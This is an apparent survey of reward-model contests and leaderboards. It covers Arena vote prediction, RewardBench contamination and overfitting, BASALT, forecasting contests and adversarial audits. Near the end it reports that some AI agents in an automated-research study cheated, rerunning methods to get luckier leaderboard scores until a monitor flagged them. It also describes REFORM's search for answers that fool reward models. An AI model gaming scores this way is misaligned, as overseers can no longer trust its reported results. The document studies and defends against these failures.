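| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | Well |
| Malik and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine tests | Only for very poor reward models |
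| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | PPO | Eight tests | Weakly |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | DPO on new answers | A learned evaluator | Usually in the wrong direction between the two types |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B | RLHF | ArenaHard, mathematics and code | Unreliably on RewardBench |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Tulu 3 8B SFT | GRPO | Ratings on downstream tasks | Well on a matched benchmark only |

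Reward models with very low accuracy produced poor policies in the experiments that included them. Above some level, higher accuracy on a general benchmark is a weak predictor of how well the trained policy performs, and other properties of the reward model matter more. That level is hard to determine because each benchmark has its own scale, but on *RewardBench 2* it seems to lie between 42 and 50, well below the best scores.

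Part of the disagreement fits the theory about how training uses a reward model. Best-of-16 chooses only among answers that the starting policy already gives, and DPO on fixed answers learns only from such answers. Reward model accuracy predicted the results of both methods fairly well. It usually predicted the results of PPO and online DPO less well. These methods let the policy write new answers in response to the reward, which gives it more opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. Only Malik and colleagues changed the method while keeping the policy and reward models the same, so only their comparison isolates the effect of the method.

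But the training method can't be the whole explanation, because the cultural study found a strong relationship under GRPO. In that study, the offline test and the outcome measured the same thing, as they did in the Arena experiment, where both were based on votes. So a developer who wants to please Arena's visitors has more reason to trust a contest ranking than a developer building an assistant for accountants does.

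We can't infer from these experiments how a contest winner would do, because none of their reward models was the best of 1,849 attempts to minimize log loss on one set of votes. The top contest entries were also much more alike than, for example, the nine reward models in the Arena experiment, which came from six developers' projects and differed in accuracy by ten points. A relationship that holds across that range may not help anyone choose between the first-place and fiftieth-place entries. Only one experiment measured which policy people preferred.

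### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train the same policy against each of several contest entries of different rank, then ask new voters to compare the results. The Arena experiment provides a template, so most of what the test needs already exists.

The entries should be far apart in the ranking. In the Arena experiment, each extra percentage point of accuracy went with about 4 more points of Arena score. If that held for contest entries, a policy trained with an entry one point more accurate would beat the other policy about 50.6% of the time. Detecting such a small advantage reliably would take roughly 56,000 votes between the two policies, not counting ties, while a five-point difference in accuracy would take about 2,200. So it would make sense to compare the winner with entries from around 100th and 1,000th place, and with a weak model such as Li's 25-minute demonstration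 model.

Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- the policy without any training
- a rule that always prefers the longer answer, to show how much of an entry's value is just a taste for length
- an established reward model such as Athene-RM-8B
- the winner's recipe applied to a model from the policy's own lineage, to separate the quality of the recipe from the effect of a mismatch

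All entries would need the same method for converting pairwise predictions to rewards. The simplest is to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, as Lai and colleagues did, but in both orders. For 8,000 prompts with 16 answers each, this takes 256,000 runs per entry. The organizers should also remove the hand-written rules for empty and identical answers, or test the entries with and without them.

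Each entry should then be tested with best-of-n, DPO on fixed answers and PPO. If the winner beat the other entries in the first two but not in PPO, developers could use contest models to select answers and label data, but not for reinforcement learning. The PPO tests should use more than one random seed. Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for each combination of policy and reward model. The Arena experiment trained only one policy per reward model, so a better result could have come from a better reward model or from a lucky run.

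It is fairer to compare the runs at the same distance from the starting policy than at the same KL penalty, because under the same penalty, entries with more confident predictions would move the policy further. The researchers should fix several distances in advance and collect votes at each one. Picking the best checkpoint afterward would hide the decline that the experiment is meant to detect.

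Finally, the experiment should add a second group of voters from outside Arena, such as professionals judging questions from their own work, to show whether an entry had learned anything beyond the tastes of Arena's visitors. Someone should also check a sample of the answers for factual errors, which voters often miss. With eight policies (four entries and four controls) and about 2,000 votes per policy, as in the Arena experiment, each group would need to cast about 8,000 votes for each training method. That could be enough to distinguish two policies whose scores differ by about 14 points, equivalent to a 52% win rate.

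## Public leaderboards for reward models

*RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in March 2024, is a benchmark for reward models with a public leaderboard but no prizes or deadline. Many of its entries are reward models that developers built for RLHF. Most of these give each answer its own score, so they don't need the conversion that a winning Arena entry would.

### The first RewardBench

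In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They chose pairs in which people can verify why one answer is better, for example because the other contains a bug. A reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing would get about 50% of items right.

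| Section | Items | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer over a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the actual question over a polished answer that misses it |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal if the request is dangerous, but an answer if it only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code over a version with errors |

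The leaderboard score is the average of the four section scores, so one Chat Hard item is worth about 0.05 points. The paper also counts some older test sets at half weight, which makes its totals slightly lower.

Ai2 published the whole test set, including which answers are better. Developers can score a model on their own computers as often as they like, and no private leaderboard checks the result afterward.

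Scores rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B led at launch, and its four section scores average 82.7. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B reached 90.8 by mid-2024, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reached 93.8 that September. About three quarters of the total gain came from the Chat Hard section, where the leader's score rose from 57.2 to 91.4.

### How Skywork-Reward reached first place

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, reached its leaderboard position mainly by choosing its training data carefully. It started with about 378,000 public preference pairs and kept 81,973 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

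Most of the pool came from Magpie, a group of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM had scored those answers. The team lowered the scores of answers from smaller or older models, which ArmoRM seemed to overrate, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics and coding pairs by score and the top 10% of the rest. It also used a safety dataset, but only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of its model already ranked correctly, because adding the others hurt the model's general performance.

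ArmoRM, which had led the leaderboard earlier, labeled 73% of the next leader's training pairs. These pseudo-labels carry the same risk as those used by the fourth-place Arena team.

| Training data | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, an older mixture | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| The selected 80,000 | 93.8 | 92.5 |

Most of the improvement over the older mixture came from the choice of sources. Selecting pairs within those sources added only about a point, though it cut the data by nearly four fifths. None of the seven alternatives tested against the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gave a higher average score.

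### The overlap with the benchmark

While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that some of their training prompts also appeared in the benchmark. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, described the problem in a GitHub post under the username natolambert, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. Lambert writes only that he "learned" about the problem, so the post doesn't make clear who noticed it first.

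A matching program flagged every training prompt that shared at least seven consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The 5,402 flagged prompts matched 673 benchmark prompts, or 23% of the total, including 297 coding problems and 233 mathematics problems. The published program searches each training source separately and would count a benchmark prompt twice if it matched two sources, so the true number of matched benchmark prompts may be lower. It compares only prompts, so a match doesn't mean the training data contained the benchmark's answers.

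Nobody seems to have copied the test deliberately. The main source of the overlap was Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose creators generated prompts by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. Some of RewardBench's prompts came from older datasets that developers commonly use for training.

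Skywork released a cleaned dataset, v0.2, without the matching Magpie Ultra pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) gives the number of removed pairs as 4,957. The team retrained both models, and their scores went up:

| Model | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 93.1 |

Both models scored higher on the reasoning section, although it had most of the overlap. The cleaned data still matched 460 benchmark prompts, but removing every matching pair barely changed the results.

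Two other comparisons suggest that the overlap was not why Skywork ranked first. Preference 700K overlapped with even more of the benchmark (800 prompts), but models trained on it scored more than five points lower. And on RewardBench 2, which consists mostly of previously unreleased prompts, the original Skywork models scored slightly higher than the cleaned ones (75.8 to 75.3 and 73.1 to 71.7). If the originals had depended on memorized prompts, they should have done worse there, though differences this small may only be chance variation between training runs.

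A team can also fit a public benchmark even when its training data doesn't overlap with the benchmark, by trying many data mixtures and keeping the one that scores best. Liu and colleagues later raised their scores to 96.8 and 95.5 with further filtering, but did not release those models. They wrote that it was unclear whether the gains reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

RewardBench also did not reveal a serious weakness in the cleaned 27B model. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, includes hard items in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which the model got only 42.1% of these items right, worse than guessing.

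### Why scores fell on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released the second version in June 2025. They found that scores on the two versions agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained. They took this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

About 70% of the 1,865 new prompts come from previously unpublished, real conversations with chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. In five of the six domains, a reward model has to pick one good answer out of four.

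| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer | Score of the original Skywork 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 73.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 40.3 |
| Math | 183 | A correct solution | 70.5 |
| Safety | 450 | An answer that rightly declines a request | 94.2 |
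| Focus | 495 | An answer to the actual question | 93.2 |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any wrong one | 82.6 |

The Ties domain also tests the sizes of the gaps between scores. If the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score higher than "brown", and by more than the difference between their own scores. Scores of 2.0 for "red", 1.6 for "green" and 0.5 for "brown" would pass, because "green" is 1.1 above "brown" and only 0.4 below "red".

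Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The change from two answers to four could in principle explain much of the drop. A model that ranks 93% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 0.93³ ≈ 80% of the time.

But the Skywork model's results suggest that the new tasks caused its drop from 93.8 to 75.8 instead. It scored above 93 on Safety and Focus, which also have four answers per prompt. About half of the drop comes from precise instruction following, a domain the first benchmark didn't have. Focus imitates part of Chat Hard with mostly new prompts, so the high score there is good evidence that the model's earlier skill was genuine.

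The fall in mathematics is harder to interpret. The old mathematics items paired a human solution with a faulty one from a language model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the human one. In the new items, language models wrote all four answers. The old mathematics items also had the most overlap with Skywork's training data, so losing either advantage could have lowered the score.

The new test set is also public. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that uses 500 of the set's items to develop instructions for a judge and tests the judge on the rest. This split is legitimate, and the paper discloses it. But a less careful developer could tune a model on all the items, and readers could not tell from the leaderboard score.

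### What the leaderboard produced

The leaderboard gave developers a reason to release models that others could use, and many did. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that Skywork's cleaned 8B model had more downloads than any other dedicated reward model it studied. Other teams built on Skywork's work. For example, *AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM as an extension of the 8B model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the cleaned 27B model in fourth place in September 2025, a year after Skywork first took the lead.

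This success also made the top entries more alike. By 2025, 16 of the top 20 used the same base model or very similar training data, according to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They considered this a sign that progress had stalled, and collected 40 million public preference pairs to train a new series. Their process had four main steps:

1. **Verify some pairs by hand.** Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, using search engines and language models as aids but making the final decisions themselves.
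2. **Find weak spots.** The team trained a reward model, tested it on the verified pairs and looked for similar unverified ones. It retrieved up to eight for each pair the model got wrong. For a correct prediction with probability p, it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up. This means four pairs at p = 0.6 and only one at p = 0.9.
3. **Label the new pairs.** Several language models judged them after seeing similar examples with human labels. The team repeated this cycle eight times.
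4. **Filter the rest automatically.** The team trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. It used this model, its best earlier reward model and the language models to check the labels on tens of millions of remaining pairs.

This left 26 million pairs. An experimental version, called 40M, also trained on pairs that the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed.

In a small-scale test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, much as Arena voters do, raised it by 0.4 points, and annotators who also had written guidelines and outside tools raised it by 3.2. This suggests that a contest organizer might get more from a smaller set of carefully checked labels than from more quick votes.

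The models in the series have at most 8 billion parameters. The table compares the two best with the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, the strongest earlier open model on average.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork-V2 8B | Skywork-V2 8B, 40M |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| Arena votes | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Correctness (five tests) | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
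| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench (content over style) | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code) | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

### Doubts about the new scores

These gains are surprisingly large. The Arena result stands out because single votes are so noisy, and GPT-4o matched only 67.7% of them.

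Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. This filter can't catch prompts shorter than 13 words. They later searched for shared runs of as few as five words in both prompts and answers, used a language model to dismiss common phrases, and found no further contamination. These checks could still miss a paraphrased prompt.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for overfitting without access to the training data. Many JudgeBench questions tell the chatbot to repeat the letter of its final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed that instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. This should not change which answer is correct.

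| Skywork model | Original items | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Original Llama 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Cleaned Llama 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M version lost its lead over the ordinary V2 model once the repeated letters were gone. The test has only 154 items, so the 13.6-point drop amounts to about 21 of them. Wang concludes that the 40M version is substantially more overfitted to these questions than the other four models. Wang also thinks its developers may have gamed the benchmark, for example by training on its data. The test gives much less reason to doubt the ordinary V2 model, whose drop was the smallest of the five.

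Wang also objected that the team had not trained a policy against its models. The March 2026 version of the paper includes such a test. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary V2 8B model raised a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average on four chat tests from 33.2 to 40.9. The cleaned 27B model from 2024 raised it only to 34.4, and the cleaned 8B model lowered it to 31.6. V2 also did best with a Qwen policy. The new series therefore seems better for training as well as on benchmarks, at least by its developers' own test. They did not report a run with the 40M version, which has the highest benchmark scores.

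### Scores in 2026

A score of 97.8 on the first RewardBench leaves little room for improvement, but researchers still use the benchmark, including in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026).

The best model scored 77.2 on RewardBench 2 when the benchmark launched, and published scores have since reached at least 86.5. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for a system in which a 27-billion-parameter language model follows detailed evaluation procedures. The ordinary Skywork-V2 8B model scores slightly lower, at 84.1, but the comparison leaves out the 40M version. The Skywork model is much smaller and produces a score directly, so it needs less compute to score the many answers that RLHF requires.

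### Leaderboards compared with timed contests

| | RewardBench and its successor | The Arena contests |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Public, including the correct choices | Hidden, with final votes cast after the deadline |
| End date | None | Fixed |
| Main reward for entrants | Reputation and adoption | Prize money |
| Basis of the labels | Mostly errors or rules that someone can check | What visitors chose |
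| Usual output | One score per answer | Probabilities for a pair of answers |
| Intended use of a winner | Training and selecting answers | Predicting votes |

Timed contests are much better at keeping the test secret. With a public test set, a high rank can reflect skill, accidental overlap or deliberate tuning, and outsiders often can't tell which. But public data makes errors easier to find. Lambert could measure the Skywork overlap because both the benchmark and the training data were open.

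A developer who wants others to adopt a reward model has to release it, but doesn't have to release its training data. Skywork published its 80,000 pairs in 2024, but Wang reported in July 2025 that it had no plans to publish the V2 data. After the 2024 case, Ai2 added a warning flag to models known to have used the overlapping dataset. Wang points out that such flags can encourage developers to hide their data, and suggests labeling every entry by how open it is. Wang also proposes secret test sets and a standard test that trains the same policy with each reward model, though the standard test would be expensive.

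The training data also reflects this difference in intended use. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, including the roughly 55,000 Arena votes from the first Kaggle contest. The model trained on the contest votes predicted other Arena votes with 67.1% accuracy, second only to a model trained on a larger set of Arena votes. But it ranked 29th on average across the seven benchmarks and scored 55.6% on RM-Bench, barely better than guessing. The winning teams used stronger methods and sometimes extra data, so their models may do better. Still, a developer who wants a general reward model would probably gain more by applying the teams' methods to broader data than by using their models.

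## Contests that judge trained agents or attack the entries

The Arena contests and the RewardBench leaderboards score models on a fixed set of answers. In some other contests, people judge a trained agent, or opponents look for an entry's mistakes. These formats are closer to how RLHF uses a reward model.

### Minecraft agents with human judges

In MineRL BASALT, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, teams trained agents to do four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The organizers chose tasks for which it is hard to write a reward function. They supplied no reward function, but gave teams recordings of people doing the tasks. The contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), also let teams use any feedback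 that contractors who knew Minecraft could give after brief instruction.

People also decided the ranking. Contractors watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The organizers used these choices to rate each agent on each task, then put the ratings on a common scale and averaged them. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same process for the second contest.

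| Year | Agent | Place | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | 1 | Hand-designed steps, with learned navigation and image recognition | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | 2 | Imitation of the recordings | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | 3 | Imitation of the recordings | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Organizers' baseline | | Simple imitation | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | 1 | Scripts, with learned movement and image recognition | 0.73 |
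| 2022 | UniTeam | 2 | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | 3 | Improved imitation with some manual rules | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Organizers' baseline | | Simple imitation | −0.32 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | 9 | Imitation plus a reward learned from human choices | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | 11 | Imitation, then a reward learned from human choices | −0.38 |
| 2022 | Better of two human players | | | 2.43 |

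(Scores from different years are not comparable.)

None of the six agents that finished in the top three used a reward model trained on human choices. The 2021 rules allowed ten hours of live human feedback during training, but none of the top teams used any.

The team NotYourRL trained a reward model on pairs of short video clips. The team had no time to collect human judgments, so it used a program to label the clips. The program ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of one acting at random, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent against it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone.

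Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. A reward model can identify a human player from the player's movements without learning what a cave looks like. An Arena entry may likewise rely on a strong chatbot's style rather than the quality of its answer. The reward model might have been more useful with real human judgments.

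KAIROS, the 2021 winner, tried such judgments the following year. People compared videos of the agent during its training, and the team fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to their choices. This gave the reward model examples of the agent's current behavior, which a preference contest does not. The agent still finished 0.04 below the baseline, a gap too small to mean much. The contest's advisers gave both KAIROS and KABasalt research prizes for their methods. Milani and colleagues use KAIROS to illustrate the tension between what organizers want to encourage and what the leaderboard rewards.

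The tasks favored teams that programmed solutions by hand. GoUp, for example, wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. BASALT is therefore weak evidence on whether learned rewards work for chatbots, which have to handle prompts that nobody planned for. But it suggests that judging trained agents is not enough to make teams build good reward models. An organizer who wants reward models would have to give every team the same policy and training method, and let teams supply only the reward.

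### The cost of human judging

The 2021 organizers needed thousands of comparisons for a stable ranking. Even then, the top three were so close that a second round of judging could have reordered them. The public leaderboard had too few judgments to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final one. Judging ended only about a week before the conference workshop, so Shah and colleagues recommend allowing three months.

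In 2022, 65 paid workers gave 3,049 valid judgments, and the organizers discarded 417 more as low quality. Each of the 15 agents received about 100 valid judgments on each of the four tasks. Between 28% and 44% of judgments were draws, compared with 80% the year before, though the organizers had also switched from contractors to a crowdsourcing site. A hundred judgments were enough to separate GoUp from the rest, but policies trained against two similar contest entries would probably differ much less than GoUp and the other agents did.

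The organizers also retrained the finalists' agents from the submitted code, with up to four days of computing. This guards against a team submitting an agent that its code could not have produced. A contest that trained a policy against each entry would include this check automatically.

### Forecasting AI systems' results on hidden tests

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 contests this year, and none is about reward models or predicting preferences between answers. One of the closest is the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, run by Stanford's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS). Teams submit code that forecasts whether an AI system answered a test question correctly. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, the code runs on recorded responses that the organizers have never released.

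The metric is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. A single forecast can't add a penalty of more than 1, so confident mistakes matter less than under log loss. AIMS calculates the score separately for each system. The code can also receive up to 31 of the system's graded answers, and the final score is a weighted average of its results after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers, with less weight on the first and last.

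The deadline is November 30 on the contest page but November 20 in AIMS's notice *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. AIMS planned to review the top entries from December 1 and does not appear to have published a final ranking yet. Two teams described their entries in November.

One entry does little more than count. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, forecast

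(2m + s) / (2 + n),

where m is a starting guess from public results, n is the number of graded answers seen and s is how many of those were correct. With m = 0.5 and two correct answers out of three, the forecast for every remaining question is 0.6. The code never reads the questions, yet it scored 0.188 in its only online run.

The other entry starts from a language model's estimate. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude a system's name, a few public facts and sample questions, and asked how often the system would be right. In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, before they were given any graded answers, versions of the entry that used this estimate scored 0.199, compared with 0.25 for versions that didn't.

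Most of this skill comes from the name. In a separate test, Claude correctly ordered 81.7% of pairs of systems from their names and sample questions alone, and 82.0% with the full descriptions. The advantage was smaller for systems released after Claude's training data ended. On eight benchmarks the team had not used in development, the estimate helped on five and hurt on three, with no measurable gain overall.

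A forecaster can therefore do well in this contest without distinguishing a system's right answers from its wrong ones. If a system gets 80% of questions right, always forecasting 0.8 scores 0.16. Scoring each system separately does not remove this shortcut, which resembles predicting Arena votes from the chatbots' names. A better test for reward modeling would measure how well an entry ranks answers from the same system. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69–91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7–42% of the differences between questions.

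Luck also affects scores, because each submission gets a fresh draw of test responses. Shan and colleagues ran their final version three times and scored 0.181, 0.130 and 0.164. Fresh draws make it harder to tune an entry to the test, but one run of each is too few to compare two entries.

Unlike the Arena contests, this one tests whether predictions carry over to unfamiliar sources, since the hidden benchmarks are not in the training data. It can't show what happens under optimization, because none of the recorded systems were trained to get high scores from a forecaster.

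Another NeurIPS contest tests predictions about people very different from Arena's usual users. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* describes a test on unreleased United Nations and World Bank surveys of about 40,000 people in 14 countries. Because the data consists of survey responses, success would not show that a model can judge chatbot answers.

### A contest with an attacking side

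NeurIPS tells reviewers of proposed contests to ask, "Are there safeguards against overfitting, gaming, reward hacking, and evaluator manipulation?" It also tells them to check for leakage and contamination. NeurIPS leaves the choice of safeguards to the organizers.

One possible safeguard is to make attacks part of the contest. The MindRL Hub challenge, a smaller contest outside NeurIPS, did this in 2026 for cognitive models, which describe how people or animals learn and decide. Its schedule had five phases:

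1. Teams build a model that predicts behavior.
2. They submit an "Interpretation Card" with an explanation that others can test.
3. Audit groups look for cases where the model fails and for simpler explanations of its success.
4. The modeling teams respond and correct their models.
5. Everyone presents the model, the attack and the response.

A preference contest could work the same way. Auditors might show that an entry's predictions barely differ from those of a rule that picks the longer answer, or write a useless answer that the entry scores highly. The correction phase would also give teams examples of their own model's mistakes, which an ordinary contest doesn't provide. But a team could fix only those examples, so the organizers would need to attack the corrected model again to see whether the correction fixed other mistakes too.

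### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

Software can do part of the auditors' work. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, developed REFORM, a method that uses a reward model's scores to search for answers it misjudges. To find bad answers with high scores, it works as follows:

1. Train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad answers.
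2. At each step of an answer, take this policy's most likely next tokens and pick the one that maximizes r + α · ln π. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer so far, π is the token's probability, and α controls how much fluency matters.
3. Keep the finished answer if the reward model scores it above the good answer in the original pair.
4. Add it to the training data with the correct label and retrain the reward model.

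A second search does the opposite, using a normally trained policy to find good answers that get low scores. The method searches for variants of only the 5% of original pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. Together, the two searches increased the training data by about a tenth.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on changes they had not built into the search. Another language model capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or made answers wordier. The retrained models lost less accuracy on average, though they did slightly worse with capitalization. In the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, they put the average improvement in robustness at 35–45% (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026).

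After retraining, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. A contest scored on accuracy would still have ranked both retrained models below the originals. On the second dataset, which is about safety, Gemini judged answers produced using the retrained model to be less harmful in best-of-16, PPO and DPO. The retrained model also slightly reduced the variety of answers on some measures.

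REFORM labels an answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it, so a poor answer from the normal policy would teach the reward model a new mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang, who had Gemini and GPT-4 check a sample, suggest adding human labels and warn that the search can't find every failure. A contest organizer could run the search on each entry and have people judge the answers it finds, which would test the entry on its own weak spots instead of on random answers.

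### AI agents against researchers' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a competition in which the entries were training methods. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

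The leaderboard used three to five benchmarks per failure. On each, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent scored zero if its method closed none of the gap on even one benchmark. An ordinary average would have given 33% to a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third.

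The gains persisted on tests that the agents had not used to tune their methods. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose one method per failure and tested it with Petri, a tool that generates new scenarios and questions a model over several turns. The chosen methods improved behavior for almost every failure and conversation length, including on larger models. Methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize, so contests that rank entries by one score on one source of votes may have the same problem.

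The safeguards were weaker against side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11–13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the researchers reported as best had been flagged.

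To compare the agents with people, the researchers paid 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the human ideas on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not see their scores and revise, while the best AI result came from roughly 150 scored attempts.

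The study shows that judging entries by the models they train can take a manageable amount of compute. Training all 1,601 methods for 30 minutes each took about 800 GPU-hours. A contest could use a similar amount of compute to train the same small policy against every reward model, at least for a first round. Short runs could still be misleading, since overoptimization may appear only later in training.

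### What each format measures and what entrants can still exploit

| Format | What it measures | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL BASALT | How well an agent does a task, in people's judgment | Thousands of paid judgments, plus retraining the finalists | Hand-written solutions to known tasks; behavior that only looks good on video |
| Predictive AI Evaluation Competition | Forecasts of AI systems' results on hidden tests | Collecting responses and keeping them secret | Reliance on a system's reputation; lucky draws |
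| MindRL Hub | Whether a model and its explanation withstand criticism | Skilled auditors' time | Flaws that auditors miss; narrow patches |
| REFORM's search, if used to test entries | How often a reward model misjudges answers chosen to mislead it | Computing, plus human checks of the labels | Flaws outside the search's reach; wrong labels |
| Automated-researcher study | A model's behavior after brief training | Computing, plus building and checking benchmarks | Repeated runs for a lucky score; harm that the benchmarks don't measure |

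An entry may survive an attack simply because the auditor didn't search enough. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, an auditor who tries 500 random answers has a 39% chance of seeing the flaw. A policy that writes 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts would produce about 128 such answers, even before training made them more common. Good auditors don't search at random and may find the flaw much sooner.
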